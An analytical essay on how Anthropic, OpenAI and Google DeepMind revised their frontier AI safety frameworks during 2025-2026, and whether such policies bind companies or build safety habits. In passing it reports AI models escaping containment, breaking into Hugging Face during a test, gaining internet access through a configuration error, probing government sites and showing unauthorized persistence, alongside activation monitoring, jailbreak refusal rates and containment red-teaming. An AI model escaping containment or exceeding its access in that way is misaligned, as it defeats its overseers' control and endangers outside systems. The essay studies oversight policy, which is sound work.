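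Version 3.0 made comparison with competitors a regular part of the policy. Anthropic may now argue in a Risk Report that its models add little to a risk that exists anyway. If it does, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

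Anthropic still commits, in two situations, to delaying a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

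OpenAI's clause, added in 2025, is narrower in some respects and applies only if OpenAI can rigorously confirm what the competitor has done. However, OpenAI also has its Safety Advisory Group consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of the clause's conditions apply to that decision. In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind stated more broadly that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

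There is a serious argument for these clauses. If a terrorist can already use an equally capable model that has no safeguards, a second developer's strict safeguards will prevent few attacks. But every developer can make the same argument at once, and each can weaken its safeguards in response to the others. OpenAI's condition limits this race by requiring the company to stay more protective than its competitor, so it cannot become the least protective developer. It can still weaken its safeguards to nearly the level of the least careful one. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had no such condition.

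### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind track

OpenAI's 2025 revision mainly changed which dangers the framework covers. It dropped persuasion. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI thought many of the problems needed solutions across society.

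Those measures may reduce manipulation, but they do not hold back a model for being too persuasive, so the revision loosened the framework on this danger. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In 2026 OpenAI covered the subject again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union.

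OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons and two kinds of autonomy into "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. One of the two is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. OpenAI thought this threat was too poorly understood to set a threshold, though it required a report on safeguards against misaligned behavior for any model at the High level in another category. The following year an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. A threshold might not have prevented this, but the case shows that a danger can become real while a developer is still deciding how to measure it.

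Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier refused to release any model above "medium" risk but would now release "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. The change is smaller than it looks because the 2023 rule was based on the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2025 levels are based on what the model can do. Either version could therefore permit the release of a dangerous model with good safeguards. OpenAI also tightened the framework modestly by introducing a separate report on how well its safeguards work.

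Google DeepMind's revisions tightened its framework more consistently. The second version recommended a security level for each capability threshold and set out a fuller procedure for approving safeguards before release. The third extended safety reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. These changes strengthened the written protections, but the reviews remained internal and outside checking did not increase to match.

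### Loosening a bad rule

A framework that nobody could loosen would preserve its early mistakes. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic had to run its full tests every three months. It found that this schedule made its teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones, and it missed one deadline by three days while improving its methods. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval, requiring tests after six months of improvements to a model or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better training methods.

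This change counts as a loosening under the scoring rule, but it may have improved the testing. Anthropic had found that some of its tests omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and more time could allow the company to add them.

A correction like this is compatible with the Revision premise if the old rule gave little protection and a new rule replaces whatever protection it did give. The move to a longer interval meets the first condition fairly well. As for the second condition, Anthropic required its testers to match the effort it expected from attackers but set no measurable standard for this. The benefit therefore depended on how its staff used the extra time.

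Self-copying models are a more difficult example. In 2023, Anthropic made a model's ability to copy itself a provisional trigger for ASL-3. In version 2.0, it required further evaluation instead, having concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic was probably right that ASL-3 was the wrong remedy, since those safeguards mainly protect against requests for help with weapons and theft of model weights, and would do little to restrain a model acting by itself.

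Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic, too, had found evidence of its models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. By then Anthropic had added a threshold for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage. This threshold addresses autonomous behavior more directly than the old trigger did.

Version 2.2 is harder to defend as a correction. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also excluded other sophisticated insiders. It argued that novices trying to build weapons were more likely to get help through a widely shared jailbreak than through stolen model weights, and that few employees could steal them.

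This makes insider theft the smaller danger, but a single employee who copied the weights could still put an unguarded model in many people's hands. Anthropic added no replacement protection when it narrowed the ASL-3 standard, and it activated ASL-3 eight days later. The timing does not prove that the company lowered the standard to fit what it had built, but nobody had yet tried to run a model under that standard. By contrast, Anthropic changed the testing interval after a year of using it.

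### Tightening after the danger has arrived

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI released the model in September 2026 under the existing framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework yet. On September 28 it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. None of the nine posts on its *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 is a new Preparedness Framework, and its November 18 account of its protections was a separate post.

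The rules OpenAI introduced in August are nevertheless demanding. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The requirement covers reinforcement learning and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which predates Astra.

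OpenAI now requires more protection at the same capability, and requires it earlier. The new rules were prompted by a model breaking into Hugging Face, so they cannot count as protection against that accident, and the tightening is valuable only for later models. The rules came partway through Astra's development but before its release.

OpenAI's own tests give some idea of whether protection kept up with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of attempts to trick it into assisting with cyberattacks, and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got past refusals fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra is also more dangerous in the hands of anyone who succeeds. It built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws. If each success with Astra could do more than about five times as much harm as one with Sol, the better refusals would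 not make up for it by themselves. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitoring and restricted access, so the whole system may do better than these figures suggest, but nobody has published the comparison of harm needed to tell.

The next version of the framework will have to address the blank at the Critical level. When OpenAI released Astra, it replaced the halt with conditional permission. If the revised text adopts Astra's safeguards as the standard, it will record what OpenAI managed to build in the summer of 2026. To tighten the framework relative to capability, OpenAI would also have to require stronger safeguards for models well beyond Astra and decide what happens if it cannot provide them.

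## Whether a company can be bound by a policy it may revise

Each time Anthropic loosened its policy, it followed its own procedure for making changes. Whether people who had relied on the old text still had a valid complaint depends on what Anthropic had promised, and people inside and outside the company disagree about that.

### Promises, intentions and targets

A developer that promises not to train a stronger model until a safeguard works invites outsiders to rely on that promise. A researcher may take a job there because of it, and a legislator may decide that a bill can wait. If the developer then trains the model without a working safeguard, it wrongs these people. It also gives others less reason to trust its later promises, even if training the model was the best choice it had left.

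A conditional promise contains an exception, such as "unless a competitor trains one first". Outsiders can rely on the promise until the exception applies, if they can tell when it does. The developer breaks the promise only if it goes ahead before the exception applies.

In a statement of intention, the developer says what it currently plans to do. Outsiders can use the statement as a forecast and reasonably expect to hear if the plan changes. Changing it does the developer little harm unless the statement was insincere from the start. With a public target, the developer names a result, usually with a date, and lets people judge whether it succeeds. Missing the target is embarrassing, but the developer may keep building models in the meantime.

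A promise can be closer to an intention if the company that made it can revise it. If a bank fixes a customer's interest rate for five years but can rewrite the contract at any time, the customer isn't protected from a rate increase. The customer has some protection if the bank needs their consent or must give a year's notice. Anthropic's rules give outsiders neither safeguard, since its board can approve a new version and the company can publish it on the day it takes effect.

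### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's 2023 policy, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, committed the company to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, which Anthropic widened in 2024 to cover careless competitors. The promise was therefore conditional, although Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, point out that the exception was in a footnote.

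Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of future protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now begins with a lower level and raises it if competitors raise theirs, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic set out the new arrangement in a table. For each capability threshold, one column lists the company's own plans and another lists its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic warns that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two columns differ most for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that each developer make a strong argument that state-backed teams could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models. The argument would also have to cover malicious insiders,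 including the chief executive, and models that have acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plans are to run research projects on security, use AI to help search its development records for signs of trouble, test its models' behavior, and publish reports on all of this.

The firmest commitment in Anthropic's own plan is to keep protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 protections it already had, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not do so. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

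The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a set of targets that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress on. By April 2026 it had met two of them, by launching the security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. A harder target was to build an in-house method that could match the combined efforts of outside participants in its bounty program at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting this target by January 1, 2027, but finished on October 6, 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

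Outsiders can also rely on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must state how high it thinks the risk from its models is, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also report missed Roadmap goals and lapses in the safeguards it described in its previous report. Most of its staff can read the unredacted text, so an employee who sees a misleading omission can object. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is good enough, and the policy does not oblige them to stop if the assessed risk is high.

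Outside review can reveal disagreements that a company assessing itself could have kept private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August 2026 report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered to its findings.

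### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because its test results were ambiguous, governments had little interest in regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could take to governments and other developers, who would then adopt safeguards too. But its biology results remained ambiguous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finished, developers had stronger models. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic therefore expected to reach the most demanding requirements with no law requiring anyone else to meet them.

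Ambiguous evidence made it hard for Anthropic to persuade others, but it did not prevent the company from keeping its own promise, because Anthropic could treat a doubtful case as dangerous and had already done so. As an example of an impossible requirement, Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which found that its own highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is SL4, one level lower. A company working at full speed may still be unable to reach SL4, but a developer that could reach it by slowing down is in the situation the original promise provided for.

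Competition is therefore the most important reason. Anthropic argued that if it stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means the company withdrew the promise before it was forced to choose whether to keep it. It also chose not to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

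### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a more general case against rigid commitments, starting with their effect on the people who assess risk. He argued that if admitting a model has crossed a threshold means stopping for years, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it has not. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to make the company secure against state hackers in that time without a pause or something close to one.

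One of Anthropic's own decisions shows how much room there was for such pressure. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's existing threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". This does not show that anyone distorted the decision, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk despite deciding that it had not crossed the threshold.

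Events after the rewrite partly support Karnofsky. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The policy would not automatically halt its work as a result, so the admission had less serious consequences for the company than it would have had under the old rules. Other explanations are possible, since its models had improved and companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose such things. METR's review also suggests that a company can still be late to admit it has met a threshold, even when the admission has few consequences.

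Karnofsky also said he had wanted policies to push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy, and spread agreement about the risks, and that a unilateral pause had never been the aim. He thought none of his goals required unbreakable promises. He argued that a company that stopped alone would look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire. It would also lose influence, because competitors take an offer to stop racing more seriously when it comes from the leader. He accepted that stopping alone might sometimes be right, but he did not trust anyone to specify the circumstances in advance.

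This is good evidence of what Karnofsky wanted, and he had written about exceptions for competitors before he joined Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of what the company had told people. He conceded that the first version gave a stronger impression of unilateral commitment than he would have liked.

Karnofsky's last premise was that a public goal motivates a company if it is ambitious but achievable, and distorts its planning if nobody believes the company can reach it. The staff who would do the work were accordingly asked whether each goal on the Roadmap was feasible. The bounty-program goal suggests that goals chosen this way can produce useful work on time. But a goal chosen for being achievable may fall well short of what the danger requires, whereas the old policy at least derived its requirements from the danger. A developer could meet every target on its Roadmap and still have models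 it could not control.

Karnofsky also preferred that a company make commitments only where it could be confident that keeping them would turn out well. A promise matters most when the company would rather not keep it, and at that point someone can nearly always argue that circumstances have changed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that anyone who wants to avoid binding commitments could use the same reasoning.

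### What staff had told outsiders

Oliver Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. He argued that the real condition was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because if they did not, they would rewrite the policy.

Habryka also reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so he could not steer toward the Sirens. Some told him that the company was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers. He had sought these conversations because he thought Anthropic had already gone back on an understanding that it would not push AI capabilities forward. He exempted Karnofsky, whose account he found consistent over the years.

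These were private conversations, and Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Evan Hubinger said his 2023 comments had described where the policy's lines were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. But Habryka's account has support from inside the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that much of the first version, and many employees' statements about it, had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they proved to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism, although he supported the new policy and did not think Hubinger's comments were a good example of the problem.

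Karnofsky answered that "revisable at will" did not describe his experience, since he had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work. Thomas recalled that many staff could see early discussion of such a change by January 2025.

A company that needs a year to drop a promise has to keep it through several generations of models, which is a real constraint. However, nothing in the policy required revisions to take a year. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard only eight days before it activated ASL-3, so at least some revisions could take effect shortly before they mattered. The delay also gave outsiders no protection because they did not know about it. For most of that year, they were reading a promise that the person responsible for improving the policy was trying to remove. Karnofsky also wanted future revisions to be somewhat easier.

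Karnofsky also disagreed with critics about what the term "living document" had led people to expect. One critic thought readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to abandon the if-then structure. Karnofsky replied that new kinds of projects often change beyond recognition and that he had expected this one to. His expectation was reasonable, but a reader could share it only by discounting the explicit language about pausing.

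### Three options and the price of trust

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, say so openly and offer other measures instead. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

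They still saw costs. A pause would have been a credible warning that might have led others to act, and they doubted that a report admitting high risk and then justifying going ahead would have the same effect. They worried that other developers would copy the retreat but not the reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They argued that if the problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

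The temptation that Williams and Freund found in the exception remains, since Anthropic can still make the same argument about competitors in a Risk Report. But the temptation is weaker, because Anthropic no longer needs that argument to avoid a mandatory pause.

A fourth option was for Anthropic to keep the old promise and prepare the new policy in case it ever had to invoke the exception. Karnofsky said this would not obviously have been wrong, but he thought that the Roadmap conflicted with the old requirements and that the old penalties would have distorted the Risk Reports.

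Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed to use it. But he argued that a company that breaks a promise, even rightly, is still answerable for having made it, and that people will trust its next promise less as a result. He now saw "no commitments, only statements of intent". When Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company was "committed" to doing at least as well on safety as competitors that were transparently doing the right thing, Mowshowitz objected to the word, which Habryka had proposed replacing with "intending".

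The difference between a commitment and an intention matters because the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is that people get angry. Karnofsky hoped readers would judge each revision on its merits and not assume that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. If everyone did that, a company would face no penalty for breaking its word as long as the new policy was sensible, and its commitments would in practice be intentions. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to behave better than its least careful competitor, but only because he thought its leaders would choose to. He put more hope in stands a company takes now than in those it says it will take later.

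### A rival three months behind

Suppose a company's newest model can do most of the company's AI research, but the company has no monitoring that would reliably catch the model tampering with its successor. Building that monitoring will take five months. A rival is three months behind, has no such monitoring either, and does not intend to stop. Stopping here means not using the model for research and not training the next one. Both companies progress at the same speed unless they stop.

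| Undertaking | What the developer must do | Position after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to wait for the monitoring | Stop for five months | Two months behind |
| Promise to wait unless a rival gets there first without it | Stop for three months, then decide | Level, if it restarts at once |
| Stated intention to wait | Stop, or announce a change of plan | Depends on what it decides |
| Public target of finishing in five months | Carry on and report whether it finishes in time | Three months ahead |

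One way to compare the risk is to add up the months in which each company uses an unmonitored model. The rival uses one for two months in every case. The developer adds no months if it makes the unconditional promise, two if it makes the conditional promise, and five if it only has a target, so the totals are two, four and seven months.

Anthropic's argument about falling behind applies fully to the unconditional promise but is much weaker against the conditional one, under which the developer loses its lead without ever trailing. The conditional promise also covers the whole period in which the developer would be the only source of danger. Still, a lead has uses, including influence over other companies, so someone could reasonably accept three extra months of risk to keep it.

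Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required the full five-month stop, since an ordinary commercial rival was not an extreme emergency. Its 2024 policy resembled the conditional promise, but its exception applied once a competitor was about to cross the threshold, and the company might have argued that three months was close enough. Under version 3.0, the company could continue immediately. When it is in the lead, Anthropic promises to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and here one will. Its promise to match careful competitors does not apply either, because this rival is not careful. Anthropic would still have to publish its risk assessment and report its progress on the monitoring.

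### The delay of November 2026

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's filing about the AI research threshold, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that he said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half the lead in the example above.

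Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, so the episode shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. It is also some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction about lone pauses, since Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But six weeks is a much easier test than the years Karnofsky had in mind, and the political climate had changed since February, as the White House had by then backed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

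Outsiders could not have relied on this delay beforehand. Anthropic alone decides when it ends, and may extend it in January if it is not satisfied with its progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he hoped to formalize such steps over time. He also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop", but he gave no test for when that would apply, so the statement only expresses an intention.

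In his response to version 3.0, Mowshowitz had pledged to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is arguably not extended, and a rising share price makes the cost hard to see. Amodei had already cited a costlier example in October. He said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Two days after the November announcement, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not.

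## Whether frameworks built safety habits inside companies

An institutional habit is a routine that a company keeps up even when it is a burden and after the people who introduced it have left. For example, a company has a habit if it screens requests for help with weapons every day for years, despite complaints from paying customers about false alarms. Following a written rule is not enough, because a company can choose an easy reading of the rule or rewrite it. Tightening security for a month after a break-in may or may not be the start of a habit, since the effort may fade once people stop paying attention.

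The Habit premise also requires that the framework caused the habit, meaning that the company would not have done the same thing without the framework. Nobody can observe that directly, but timing helps. If a company took a measure before anyone thought a model had reached a threshold, the threshold is unlikely to explain the measure. Comparing companies that faced similar pressure under different rules also helps. The two best-documented cases are Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI's handling of Astra.

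### ASL-3 at Anthropic

To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic needed classifiers that would hold up against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Karnofsky described how many departments had to cooperate on this. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, make them cheap and fast to run, and keep adapting those systems as the classifiers changed. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Anthropic also had to ensure that partner companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of these people had different managers, more urgent work and their own views about what was dangerous.

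Karnofsky believes that without "something very much like the RSP", some teams would have prioritized protection, others would not, and it would have been weak. The policy gave them a common goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might affect it and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky also says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks.

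A rival explanation is that Anthropic employs people who worry about these weapons and would have built the classifiers anyway. Karnofsky himself has come to think that some companies do good things after adopting a policy because they have employees who truly believe in it. Those employees could have caused both the policy and the classifiers. But worried researchers could not have made other departments and partner companies use a classifier, even if they could have built one by themselves, so the policy is more likely to have caused the company-wide rollout than the invention. Even then, a firm internal order from the chief executive might have achieved the rollout without a public framework.

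The clearest sign of a habit comes from a reporting requirement. The policy required Anthropic to explain in writing why its safeguards met the standard, and the company published a redacted version as Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering the information in one place showed the company where its defenses were weakest. Later, when staff considered granting an exemption or changing how a classifier worked, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged changes that increased risk, though it didn't forbid them. The Risk Reports that version 3.0 of the policy requires could have a similar effect.

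Anthropic has kept the classifiers running for a year and a half, despite the cost and the complaints. It is less clear whether the routine would continue if the people who run it left, because much of the coordination went through the Responsible Scaling Officer and his advisers. Karnofsky was also unsure that resistance to jailbreaks on these few subjects had been worth so much effort. He valued the work mainly because it showed that a policy can get a company to finish a difficult safety project.

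Karnofsky called the results for security mixed. ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft, and in response the company expanded its security work, paid more attention to the weights, and concentrated on a few measures. The main one was a limit on how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes a very large file slow to steal. He thought the expansion was good but had doubts about the narrow focus, because the same effort might have gone into less impressive protection against a wider range of threats.

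Staff were also confused about what the security standard was for. It could be read as achievable but not very ambitious, or as ambitious but out of reach. A company can comply with a rule like this without changing much, so the classifiers are better evidence for the Habit premise than the security work is.

### Reasons not to declare a threshold

ASL-3 was demanding, but Anthropic could meet it. People at the company understood ASL-4 to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and perhaps making the classifiers resist state-backed users too. Declaring that a model had reached the next threshold would have meant something close to a pause, so Karnofsky worried that nobody would want to declare it. Williams and Freund add that this reluctance could mislead outsiders about the risk.

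Suppose evaluators think there is an even chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If declaring the threshold crossed means switching on classifiers that are nearly ready, a mistaken declaration wastes some computing power and annoys some customers. If it means stopping for two years, a mistaken declaration could ruin the company. The evidence is the same in both cases, but in the second the evaluators have a strong reason to wait for more. They can delay without lying, by ordering another study or deciding that the threshold's wording demands slightly more than the model has shown.

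This is a serious problem for the Habit premise, because a framework is supposed to get a company used to looking for danger. Anthropic's solution was to give up the promise to pause, which made declarations less burdensome. It could instead have kept the promise and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, since the incentive arises only when the company that would have to pause also makes the judgment. Karnofsky considered outside review important but experimental, and worried about committing Anthropic to it before suitable reviewers existed. He conceded that the threshold for mandatory review should ideally be lower, and said it was set so high partly because Anthropic had run short of time.

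Lower thresholds would also give companies more practice. A company that crosses a threshold once every year or two has few chances to make its response routine. After Anthropic activated ASL-3, one critic wished it had set its AI research threshold at the ability to complete software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. An earlier version of the policy had treated that ability only as a checkpoint. The critic wanted Anthropic to rehearse its procedures before having to apply them to models that could replace its researchers.

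### Astra and the break-in that came first

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached Critical, the company's top threshold, for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

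OpenAI had written the rule more than a year earlier, in April 2025. It said that a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework listed none, so OpenAI had to halt further development until it specified some. OpenAI chose its controls at once and halted only the work that fell short of them, so some training and testing of Astra continued. This satisfies the rule only if controls that OpenAI chose in a day or so count as "specified."

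The harder question is how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI had other reasons to slow down in 2026.

| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | Immediate cause | Role of a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could run code or reach the internet, July | Hugging Face break-in | None |
| Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in | Probably none at first |
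| Astra work below the new security standard, from August 7 | Possible Critical rating | Direct |
| Its largest reinforcement learning run, until August 28 | Break-in and possible Critical rating | Partial |
| Astra's release, until September 3 | Possible Critical rating, with lessons from the break-in | Direct |
| Training of its most capable models, from about September 25 to October 1 | A containment failure | None |
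| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced September 28 | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior | None cited |

The slowdown began before the Critical finding. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored code execution in a more limited form and reviewed each kind of work separately. In its September account, OpenAI linked the two-week pause in training to the break-in, as Fortune (2026) had in August. In the week of the Astra announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

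Comparing OpenAI's own models gives a better idea of what the threshold added. The August monitoring rules covered GPT-5.6 Sol only in reinforcement learning and tests, but OpenAI also monitored Astra whenever it used tools for anything else. OpenAI drew this distinction after the break-in, so the break-in does not easily explain why Astra needed more monitoring than Sol. The Critical finding does, although OpenAI might have monitored the model most capable of hacking more closely under any policy.

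Astra came out 27 days after the August announcement, so the Critical finding delayed its release by at most about four weeks, unless staff had already slowed down because they expected the result. The delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI had not announced a release date and some of the security work was already under way. The finding's effect on the largest training run is harder to assess. That run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI gave both the break-in and the finding as reasons for its caution.

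OpenAI was also under political pressure, so it might have slowed down even without a framework. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

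Anthropic also had incidents that summer but no longer had a rule that would make it stop. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were solid enough to make a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report. It did not slow down, whereas OpenAI, which had a halting rule, did. This fits the claim that rules matter, but the companies' incidents were of different kinds. Anthropic's models had used internet access given to them by mistake, while OpenAI's had escaped from a restricted environment.

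The evidence suggests that the break-in caused OpenAI to slow down and that the framework then shaped how the company treated Astra. The framework required OpenAI to decide whether the model had reached the Critical level and whether the safeguards were good enough for release. On September 1, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough to release it.

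This case is also compatible with Karnofsky's argument about incentives, even though OpenAI declared its highest level on ambiguous evidence. The framework left OpenAI free to decide which safeguards would suffice, and OpenAI had already stopped much of the relevant work. The declaration therefore set the company back by weeks, whereas Karnofsky had expected a declaration at Anthropic to set that company back by years.

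### Pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI's next pause came about three weeks after it released Astra. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). About five days later, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and it resumed on October 1. The pause did not involve a capability threshold. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face break-in had proved insufficient.

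The condition for resuming did not come from the framework either. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

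During this pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and researchers were concerned about unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Earlier in the summer, the company had paused staff access to another model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. Staff used those failures to write new tests and improve the monitoring before restoring limited access.

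A defender could argue that OpenAI was getting into the habit of pausing. It had paused several times in three months, giving something up each time, and the later pauses went beyond what its framework required. A sceptic could answer that most of these pauses followed an accident or a failure in use, and that repeatedly reacting to problems is not yet a habit. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for the defender, because OpenAI delayed the model's release in response to its researchers' concerns. But it announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House, when the whole industry was under pressure to slow down.

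If OpenAI was forming a habit, the framework deserves only limited credit. Its thresholds measure what a model can do, while these decisions were about what models did without permission. OpenAI had left long-range autonomy in a research category with no threshold. Stopping in August may have made it easier for staff to stop again in September, in which case the Astra episode helped indirectly.

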